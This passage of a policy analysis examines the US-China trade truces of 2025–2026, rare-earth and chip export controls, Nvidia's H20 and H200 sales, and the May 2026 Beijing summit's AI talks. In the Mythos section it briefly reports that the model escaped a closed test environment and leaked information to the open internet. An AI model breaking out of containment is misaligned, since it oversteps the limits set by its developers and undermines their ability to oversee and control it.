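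Neither government published the London terms, and American Global Strategies (2025), a consultancy, noted that there was no joint statement or fact sheet. Outsiders therefore have to infer the deal from what officials said and did. On 27 June the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that it would approve export applications for eligible items and that the United States would remove a series of restrictions "accordingly" (CGTN, 2025). In the first days of July the Commerce Department lifted the software restrictions, which had lasted about five weeks, withdrew its licensing letters to ethane producers and told GE Aerospace that it could again ship engines to COMAC, the Chinese planemaker. The administration also dropped its threat against Chinese students.

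The United States cancelled its restrictions, while China kept its licensing system and approved applications under it. Beijing could slow the licences again at any time, as it had just done after Geneva, without announcing a new policy or openly breaking a promise.

The main American controls stayed out of the bargain. TTNews reported that the effective ban on selling China high-end chips was not on the table in London, to the relief of some China hawks in Washington. (In July the administration did reverse its April ban on Nvidia's weakened H20 chip, which some officials tied to these talks.)

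### How rare earths work as counter-leverage

China's power over rare earths comes mostly from its refineries. In 2024 it mined 61 percent of the world's key rare earths and had 91 percent of the refining capacity for them, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by S&P Global (2026). A country that opens a mine may therefore still have to send its ore to China.

Carmakers felt the shortage first. They use rare earths in electric motors, sensors, seat belts, speakers, power steering and automatic transmissions, so petrol cars need them too. By June 2025 companies had sent Chinese officials hundreds of licence applications, and CSIS estimated that the officials had approved only about a quarter. Ford had shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, less than two months after the controls began. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift. Several suppliers' plants in Europe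 closed, and the head of a German magnet maker warned that car factories could be idle by mid-July.

The metals are cheap. In April 2026 a kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, used in the strongest magnets, cost about $120 in North America. But a car company can't sell a vehicle that is missing part of its steering, so a shortage costs it far more than the metal is worth.

Replacing China's rare earth supply takes years. In mid-2025 the United States had no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. CSIS reported that MP Materials, the main American producer, expected to be making 1,000 tons of magnets a year by the end of 2025, less than 1 percent of the 138,000 tons China made in 2018. The Pentagon's goal of a complete American supply chain by 2027 covers only military needs. In Australia, the developers of one large project hope to supply 4 percent of world demand for neodymium and praseodymium,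 starting in 2032.

Chip controls work much more slowly than rare earth controls. A Chinese AI lab that can't buy Nvidia's best chips will train smaller models next year, but it won't have to shut down this month. The lead-first writers were counting on years of pressure. In a dispute that lasts a few weeks, the country whose factories stop first is in more of a hurry to settle, as the United States was in May 2025.

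China takes a risk each time it restricts rare earth exports, because it gives other countries a reason to pay for mines and refineries. The United States has the same problem with chips, since its export controls encourage China to make its own chips.

### Busan, October 2025

The London deal held through the summer. The negotiators met again in Stockholm at the end of July, and in August the two governments renewed the tariff pause, as the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) records. In the autumn, each government introduced a much broader export control.

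The American one was the affiliates rule, which the Commerce Department published on 30 September. The department keeps a blacklist, called the Entity List, of foreign organisations that can't receive controlled American goods without a licence. Until then the restrictions didn't apply to a listed company's subsidiaries unless officials had listed them separately, so the company could buy through a firm it owned. The new rule automatically extends the restrictions to any firm that is at least half owned by listed companies. Officials add the stakes together, so a firm with two listed shareholders holding 30 and 25 percent would be covered. They also count indirect ownership, which extends the rule to subsidiaries of subsidiaries. The administration had drafted such a rule before the London meeting, and officials had argued about how to time it without upsetting the talks.

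Nine days later, on 9 October, China announced far wider controls on rare earths. It also put controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The new rules applied worldwide.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend China's new rare earth controls and the new US affiliates rule for a year. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) described this as an exchange in which China paused its controls and, according to Beijing, the United States agreed to roll back its restrictions on Chinese companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the two suspensions separately. Bloomberg's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the delay one of the key American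 concessions.

The rest of the deal covered ordinary trade issues. The United States cut its fentanyl tariffs by 10 percentage points and extended the Geneva suspension of another 24 points until November 2026. China promised to restrict fentanyl ingredients, drop its retaliatory tariffs, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. Both sides suspended the port fees and other measures they had imposed in their dispute over shipbuilding.

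The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless officials extended the suspension (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). This made the suspension quite a good bargaining tool, since Washington could carry out its threat by doing nothing. The bureau estimated that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications over the year because of the suspension. That small figure probably understates what China gained, because many American sellers who expect a refusal never apply.

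Neither side had gained much by mid-November. Each had suspended for a year a measure it had introduced in the previous few weeks. The timing suggests that China introduced its October controls partly in response to the affiliates rule. If so, Washington suspended the rule to remove a threat that the rule had helped provoke.

### The truce in 2026

China suspended its October controls but kept the licensing it had introduced in April 2025, even though the White House claimed after Busan that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. In May 2026, Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* reported that China was still tightly restricting some of the metals and disrupting American aerospace and semiconductor manufacturing. It interpreted the White House's latest statement as a tacit admission that the Chinese system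 would remain in place.

By then the Supreme Court had also struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, including those on China, though the two governments appeared to have agreed on how to restore the tariffs on China, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. Pak (2026) reported for NPR that neither government would confirm after the Beijing summit that the truce would continue beyond November, although China said continuing it would benefit both countries.

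On 23 September Bessent announced a two-month extension after meeting He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the trade talks. He said they had met to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was meeting its commitment on soybeans but falling short on other farm products. Five days later Beijing confirmed the extension and said it would give both sides room to assess how they were carrying out their arrangements, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

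The legal steps followed in November. The Commerce Department extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, and China extended its suspension of its October 2025 controls and of its tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 27 American organisations, according to the Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026). These suspensions now run to about 10 January 2027.

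After the September summit, the White House said the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump had declared the matter settled almost a year earlier, and China had first promised in Geneva to lift its countermeasures sixteen months before the summit.

### Whether anyone raised AI safety

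There is no sign that either government asked for a limit on AI in any of the three rounds. The Geneva statement covers tariffs, Chinese countermeasures and a schedule for more talks. The White House's list for Busan has ten Chinese commitments and four American ones, and none concerns how anyone builds or uses AI, though the list is detailed enough to mention hardwood logs. This is only the American account, and the two presidents may well have discussed AI without agreeing on anything. But the White House called the deal a "massive victory" and had good reason to publish any safety concession it had won.

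The London agreement is harder to judge because nobody published the terms. Still, officials from both countries repeatedly described the exchange, before and after, in terms of minerals, export restrictions and students. Hassett said that once the two sides had settled the rare earths issue, they could return to negotiating "smaller matters".

The September 2026 Washington summit produced both the two-month extension of the truce and the AI incident channel. Neither government published any term that made one depend on the other, and ChinaTechNews describes the AI discussions as separate from the economic ones. Bessent was working on both, so he could have linked them.

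### Did the United States prove its leverage or find its limit?

The administration's supporters can point to two episodes in 2025. In the first, China held back rare earths, Washington restricted design software and other goods, and within weeks China was approving export licences. In the autumn, Washington introduced the affiliates rule, and China suspended controls that would have hurt manufacturers everywhere. Whatever other factors were involved, Beijing wanted these American measures removed and made concessions to achieve that. Both episodes count against the view that China will never make concessions over technology controls.

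The political scientist Henry Farrell read the same events as a sign of American weakness. After the London deal, he and Abraham Newman argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States had to prepare for a world in which it was no longer the only country with economic chokepoints. By their account, it was "ratcheting back its own threats" to persuade its adversaries not to cripple parts of its economy. Farrell applied this argument to AI in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, from his newsletter Programmable Mutter. He described a Washington consensus, shared by Jake Sullivan and Dario Amodei among others in his account, that whoever reached human-level AI first would probably win and that America's hold on advanced chips would keep China from getting there. He thought both parts of that consensus were failing.

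Farrell's doubt that such AI was close has aged badly. By May 2026 a single Anthropic model, Mythos, had both governments worrying about cyberattacks. His point about chokepoints doesn't depend on that forecast, and the outcome at Busan supported it. After he wrote, Washington tried the affiliates rule, a stronger control than any it had used before London, and China answered with a stronger control of its own. Bloomberg's *Trump Touts Rare-Earth Win in Talks Showing Xi's Strong Hand* (2025) judged that Trump "had to give at least as much as he got".

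Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, reached a similar view from the record up to May 2026. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, he called the tactic of escalating to de-escalate a dead end that did damage "without creating stable leverage". He argued that every control invites retaliation, and that companies and allies suffer as the two governments go back and forth. He scorned people in Washington who assume that the country can end its dependence on rare earths quickly and painlessly, and production figures support him.

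Other critics worried that the talks would encourage China to demand more concessions. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said that bargaining over export controls was unprecedented and would let Beijing insist on discussing them in all future talks. She may have overstated the novelty, since Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE during trade talks in 2018, at Xi's personal request. But in 2025 officials were openly imposing controls in order to trade them away. Geoffrey Gertz, who had worked on the National Security Council, had no strong view on whether the restrictions mattered for security, but he also expected China and others to keep pushing now that Washington had "opened the door".

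Making export controls negotiable isn't obviously bad for someone who wants a safety bargain, since nobody can trade chips for limits on AI otherwise. The more serious problem is that it weakens the controls' credibility. The Commerce Department said in May that selling design software to China carried an unacceptable military risk, then let the sales resume in July because China was shipping magnets. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the next control announced in the name of security was also negotiable, and an American ally might wonder why it should adopt the same controls.

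The lead-first side's strongest reply is that Washington never used its greatest source of leverage, the ban on high-end AI chips. It kept the ban out of the London talks, and CSIS's *London Calling* listed the semiconductor restrictions among the Chinese concerns that still appeared to be excluded from negotiation. Offering those chips might have won far more than licences for magnets. This is a fair point, but China had not used all its leverage either, and CSIS warned that both sides might be learning to hold on to every source of leverage they had.

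On balance, the United States did have leverage, but mostly to defend itself by getting China to reverse measures it had just taken. On rare earths, US export controls achieved no more than that, and Beijing kept the licensing system it had built in April 2025. A safety agreement would require more of China, which would have to accept a new limit on something it wants to build and could still use rare earths as leverage in the negotiations.

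### What Washington asked for

The United States held things that China wanted. Some came from its lead in the technology behind AI, above all chip-design software and the affiliates rule, which threatened to cut off thousands of firms with blacklisted owners from American suppliers. Others, such as ethane and jet engines, had nothing to do with AI. Because Washington offered the software, ethane and jet engines together in London, no one can tell how much the software contributed to the result.

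Unlike Biden, Trump both threatened to withhold controlled exports and offered to release them. His officials said openly that the restrictions were meant for bargaining. In return they asked for rare earths, and later for soybean purchases, fentanyl controls and relief for American companies. As far as the public record shows, they never asked for a safety concession.

China made real concessions, and it probably would not have made them so soon without US pressure, since it had been delaying the licences before Washington acted. None of the concessions limited China's AI, so the truces were not a safety bargain, but they don't show that one was impossible. For five weeks in the summer of 2025, the United States restricted the tools for designing AI chips. China badly wanted the restriction lifted and Washington was willing to lift it, but Washington didn't ask what Beijing would agree to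 on AI in return.

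## The sale of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

The trade bargains of 2025 left out the best American AI chips, which supporters of the lead-first strategy would most want to bargain with. The Trump administration decided on chip sales separately. It cut off sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July and asked for a share of the revenue in August. In December it offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Beijing let few H200s in, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping them. What Washington asked for the chips matters because they are the most tangible form of the American lead in compute.

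### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's export rules. Those rules limited chips mainly by processing power, so Nvidia reduced the H20's processing power and kept the fast memory. Training a large model takes a great deal of processing, but running one (inference) depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read the model from memory, which the H20 did rather well.

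On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government was worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and would keep the requirement in place indefinitely. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and eventually wrote off about $4.5 billion. Some critics thought the government had acted too late. One group, quoted in a Reuters story carried by Fidelity (*Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*), wrote that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the existing rules on supercomputers.

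Three months later the government changed its mind. Nvidia announced in mid-July that Washington had promised to grant the licences, and two cabinet members presented the decision as part of the trade talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. But Bessent had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

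Without seeing the London terms, outsiders can't tell whether American officials agreed there to allow H20 sales in exchange for faster rare-earth licences. The officials may instead have decided afterwards, once Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump. In that case, calling the decision part of the deal made a favour to Nvidia look like a trade with China. AI safety isn't part of either account.

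Lutnick also gave a quite different reason that week, which was to sell Chinese developers enough American technology to get them "addicted" to it. This undercuts the idea that the H20 was leverage. If the United States benefits from the sales themselves, Beijing has no reason to make a concession in return.

### The government's share

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these Chinese sales in return for the licences. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down. The arrangement was legally questionable, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging a fee for an export licence. By the end of the month the government had not issued a rule for collecting the money.

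H20 sales were too low for the US government to collect much money. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that it had any back door, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

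Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, and raised the government's cut to 25 percent, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. Officials changed how the cut would be collected, using a tariff on imports to avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia in Taiwan, and under the new arrangement they pass through the United States on their way to China. They incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

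### What the H200 offer contained

The Commerce Department measures a chip's processing power by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H200 does roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores just under 16,000. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the H20 and H200, and for the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation.

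| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second | Possible with a licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | Possible with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB per second | Barred |

The H200 reads its memory only slightly faster than the H20, but it has almost seven times the processing power. It is well suited to training models, unlike the H20. It has less than half the B200's processing power.

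The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* formally changed the policy in January 2026. Until then, officials had refused licences for these chips by default. Under the new rule, they would judge each application on its merits if the chip was no more powerful than the H200 or AMD's equivalent and was already on sale in the United States. According to JD Supra, the chip must score below 21,000, which allows the H200 but not Blackwell.

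Some of the other conditions protected American customers. The seller had to show that Chinese orders would not use up production capacity that Americans needed. Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026) reported that total shipments to China were capped at 50 percent of the volume made for the American market. The buyer had to adopt compliance procedures, including screening its own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the product's performance and security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Chinese buyers also could not use the chips for military purposes. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the Commerce Department would still apply a presumption of refusal to anyone who shipped the chips from a third country or transferred them within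 China.

The department approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. If the others had the same limit, Washington was offering China up to about a million chips.

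### How many chips China received

For months, no H200s reportedly reached China. In May 2026, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributed this to the Communist Party's restrictions on purchases. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had shipped "very few". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) treated this as confirmation of the first deliveries. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. At the end of that month, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

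Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Another source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. She said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

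The Reuters and Nvidia figures do not match. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Even at $25,000 each, a low price, the money would pay for fewer than 100,000. Middlemen may have bought many of the stored chips elsewhere and brought them to Hong Kong, or Nvidia may have recorded some of the revenue in another quarter. The stockpile may also be much smaller than the two people believed.

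As of early December 2026, public evidence suggests that tens of thousands of H200s are on the mainland and an uncertain, possibly much larger number are in Hong Kong. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips stored there have already reached China. But the mainland has its own customs border, where Chinese officials are stopping them.

Three days after Kress spoke, Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were probably many years behind. His description was a little misleading because it suggests that Chinese companies didn't want the H200, when they wanted it badly and needed their government's permission.

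### Why Beijing held back

The Chinese government is afraid of depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. It had good reason to be after April 2025, when Washington banned the previously legal H20 without warning the buyers. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist quoted in the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026), said Chinese policymakers seemed ready to "absorb short-term pain" in the hope of protecting themselves from American chokepoints later. Lutnick's remark about addiction probably added to their fear, since he was describing roughly the outcome they wanted to avoid.

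Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers. Huawei and its smaller competitors need sales to pay for their next designs, and they need programmers to write software for their chips instead of Nvidia's. An open market in H200s would take both away from them. Days after Trump's December announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited his remark in January.

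The companies see it differently because they have users to serve now, and no Chinese chip yet matches the H200 for training. Prices on the mainland's unofficial market are better evidence of demand than statements by ministers or chief executives. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

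Chinese officials settled on rationing H200s. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that they had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but had to use Chinese processors first for inference. Regulators also told companies that they could send chips to Hong Kong. Rationing gives Chinese labs some help with training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves most of the market for domestic suppliers. But Beijing has not been consistent. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

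Some of China's reluctance to buy the chips may have been bargaining. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to make good AI chips. Beijing could want this very much and still have little interest in H200s, because access to the memory would reduce China's dependence on American chips, while buying H200s would increase it. But its negotiators do not seem to have pushed hard for any easing of chip controls by the spring of 2026. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chip controls from the Beijing summit in May partly to China's "reduced urgency" about them.

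This complicates the lead-first strategy, which treats China as a single customer. Chinese AI companies badly want H200s, but only the Chinese government can sign an agreement on AI safety, and it was rejecting the chips.

### The restrictions of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress had forecast that these rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

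American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. If Trump was right about Lutnick, fear of Chinese retaliation kept American chips accessible to China for months.

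On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict remote access to American superintelligence technology. According to the announcement by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed the department to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

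Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main provision. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million. By the figures in the table, that is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a small fraction of what it takes to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips across several sites.

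The rule also applies to chips already abroad. An operator that bought them for a customer in, say, Malaysia needs a licence before letting a Chinese company use more than the permitted amount. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the limit before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Other provisions deal with smuggling and manufacturing. Sellers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Chip factories also have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. Otherwise a Chinese company could have a foreign factory make its AI chip by passing it off as one the controls don't cover.

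None of this bans the H200. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. Nvidia may have stopped shipping it because of the scandal, the risk of Congress stepping in, Beijing's import restrictions or some private instruction. Huang has since returned as chief executive, after Trump lobbied for his return, and has a strong reason to resume shipments.

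China objected to the rule on rented chips much more loudly than it had ever asked for H200s. Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later China extended a pause on its own export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said in a story carried by The Straits Times that China was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China still had many options. Much of China's response depends on how strictly the United States enforces the rule.

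### The arguments over selling

Huang defends the sales by arguing that American companies should not abandon one of the world's biggest markets, least of all to Huawei. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argues that refusing to sell speeds up China's efforts to make everything itself. Kessler defended the January rule similarly, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Nvidia stands to make billions from the sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong, and China is in fact pursuing self-sufficiency.

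Selling chips to China now could increase American leverage later, because a country whose AI industry runs on Nvidia has more to lose from a cutoff. But if Washington stopped sales in 2028, China could still use every H200 it had already bought, and the cutoff would affect only new orders, repairs and software updates. China had also planned for another cutoff after experiencing one. Selling therefore gives China computing power immediately in return for leverage that the United States might have later, if a future president were willing to use it.

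China hawks in Washington argue the opposite. Compute is Chinese labs' scarcest resource, and the H200 is better than any chip they can buy at home. A million H200s would have roughly the raw processing power of 440,000 B200s. Dario Amodei, whose entente strategy depends on withholding chips, compared the policy at Davos in January 2026 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is exaggerated, and his company competes with the Chinese labs, but he is right that such sales narrow the lead he wants to bargain with. The damage has been limited so far because Beijing blocked most of the chips.

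A supporter of negotiation could accept either of those arguments and still object to what the United States got in return. Trump said that he had personally told Xi about the H200 decision and that Xi had responded positively, but he announced nothing that China would do in exchange and instead asked Nvidia for money. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of sales brings in about $600 million, which is very little for the US government, and Beijing pays none of it directly. Reuters says Washington and Beijing negotiated the arrangement, so the offer may have helped to preserve the trade truce, though neither government has published a term to that effect.

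This objection seems the strongest of the three, with one large reservation. Beijing refused most of these chips when the only condition was a tariff on Nvidia, so it is hard to see why it would have accepted limits on its AI to get them. If the United States had demanded safety concessions for the H200, it would probably have gotten nothing, and China would have had a better excuse for refusing.

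The same doesn't necessarily apply to other things the United States could withhold. Memory, chipmaking tools and rented computing power would help China without holding back its domestic chipmakers as directly, and China's reaction in November suggests that rented chips matter to it. Blackwell chips would raise the same fear of dependence as the H200 but would be harder to turn down.

### Whether Washington attached a safety condition

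Neither the H20 licences nor the H200 rule came with any known condition about AI safety. The H200 rule does have what officials call security conditions, but these are different. The laboratory test, for example, checks the chip, not the AI trained on it, and customer screening is meant to keep the chips away from buyers the US government distrusts.

The ban on military use comes closest to a limit on how anyone uses advanced AI. It is a condition of an American licence and binds the company that buys the chip, but the Chinese government has promised nothing. Nobody has described a way for American inspectors to check how a chip is used in a Chinese data centre. The ban also allows a buyer to train as powerful a model as it likes, skip every safety test and release the model publicly.

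Washington could have asked for more, for example by offering licences only to companies that tested their models for dangerous abilities and shared the results, or by tying the whole programme to a Chinese promise to report serious accidents. The companies might have agreed, given the prices they were paying on the unofficial market. The November restrictions have no such terms either. Their stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing controls, and the administration did not offer to soften them in return for Chinese action on AI safety.

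### What the United States got for its chips

The United States' lead in compute gave it chips that Chinese companies wanted enough to pay three times the old price. The Chinese government wanted them much less. If Reuters's sources are right, the government was prepared to leave hundreds of thousands of chips in storage to protect its own industry.

The US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them. It also offered the H200, with licences for about ten companies, and then restricted the renting of chips abroad. It offered its AI lead for sale more openly here than in any other case.

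The Trump administration asked Nvidia for 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China and 25 percent of the revenue from H200 sales. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent are right, it also sought rare earths from China in exchange for allowing the H20 sales. It did not ask for a safety concession at any point.

China conceded nothing on AI in return for the chips. The H20 sales may have helped speed up rare-earth licences in 2025, but Washington was offering other exports at the same time. Washington never asked for a limit on AI, so the chip sales can't prove that China would have refused one. They do show that Beijing valued the H200 less than many people in Washington assumed. Beijing may value rented computing power more. The overseas data centres that provide it to Chinese companies need American licences by mid-February 2027, two months after Trump and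 Xi are due to meet in Miami.

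## The Beijing summit of May 2026

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart official talks on AI, which had lapsed after one day in Geneva two years earlier. Five weeks before the summit, Anthropic had announced a model that Chinese companies could not use. Scott Bessent said Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. The summit is probably the best candidate for a case in which the American lead in models alone brought China into talks.

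### Mythos and who could use it

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model independently found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. It also escaped from a closed test environment and leaked information to the open internet.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it shared a limited version with about a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, so that they could find the holes in their systems before attackers did. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access, according to a June report in Fortune (2026), but Chinese companies did not.

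Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software as American ones. In comments translated by ChinaTalk, analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Glasswing's members could learn of a flaw and fix it quickly, while Chinese companies stayed exposed until they found it themselves. The analysts overstated this a little, because once someone publishes a fix for a program like FFmpeg, Chinese users can install it too. But published fixes don't help with flaws that the members know about and haven't fixed yet, or with software that only China uses.

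Chinese officials took longer to worry about Mythos. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's forum on the summit that they first regarded it as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but later began to fear that American firms would build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving its telecoms and logistics networks exposed. The Chinese technology press had taken the model seriously from the first days. ChinaTalk found few writers who doubted Anthropic's claims, though one imagined Dario Amodei selling protection and ranking customers by how much they paid and how closely they shared Anthropic's values.

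In April a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and they refused. The New York Times broke the story, which Telecomlive summarised in *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the National Security Council was alarmed to hear of it. If the American officials were right, the Chinese government wanted something that came directly from the American lead in models.

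### Two days in Beijing

Mythos had frightened officials in Washington too. Lawder reported that they thought criminals or terrorists might use it to disrupt financial markets, and that Bessent's Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to repair their systems. Trump's diplomatic team hoped to open a formal channel on AI at the summit, according to Reuters reporting that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai cited beforehand. When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about such a plan, its spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit.

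Trump and Xi met on 14 May at the Great Hall of the People. In a CNBC interview broadcast that day, Bessent said the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. He said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing was interested. Semafor quoted him calling the United States "the undisputed leader in the world". The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced AI industry". Bessent, who expected to run the AI talks, also said that he had no knowledge of the licences for Nvidia's H200 chips and that licensing was a matter for the Commerce Department.

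CNBC wrote that the two countries had "unveiled a protocol" on best practices, but Bessent had said they were going to set one up, and neither government published a text at the summit. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. Chinese labs publish many of their best models for anyone to download. If Beijing took the aim literally, it would have to stop them from publishing the most capable ones. That would significantly limit Chinese AI, but there is no sign that he asked for it.

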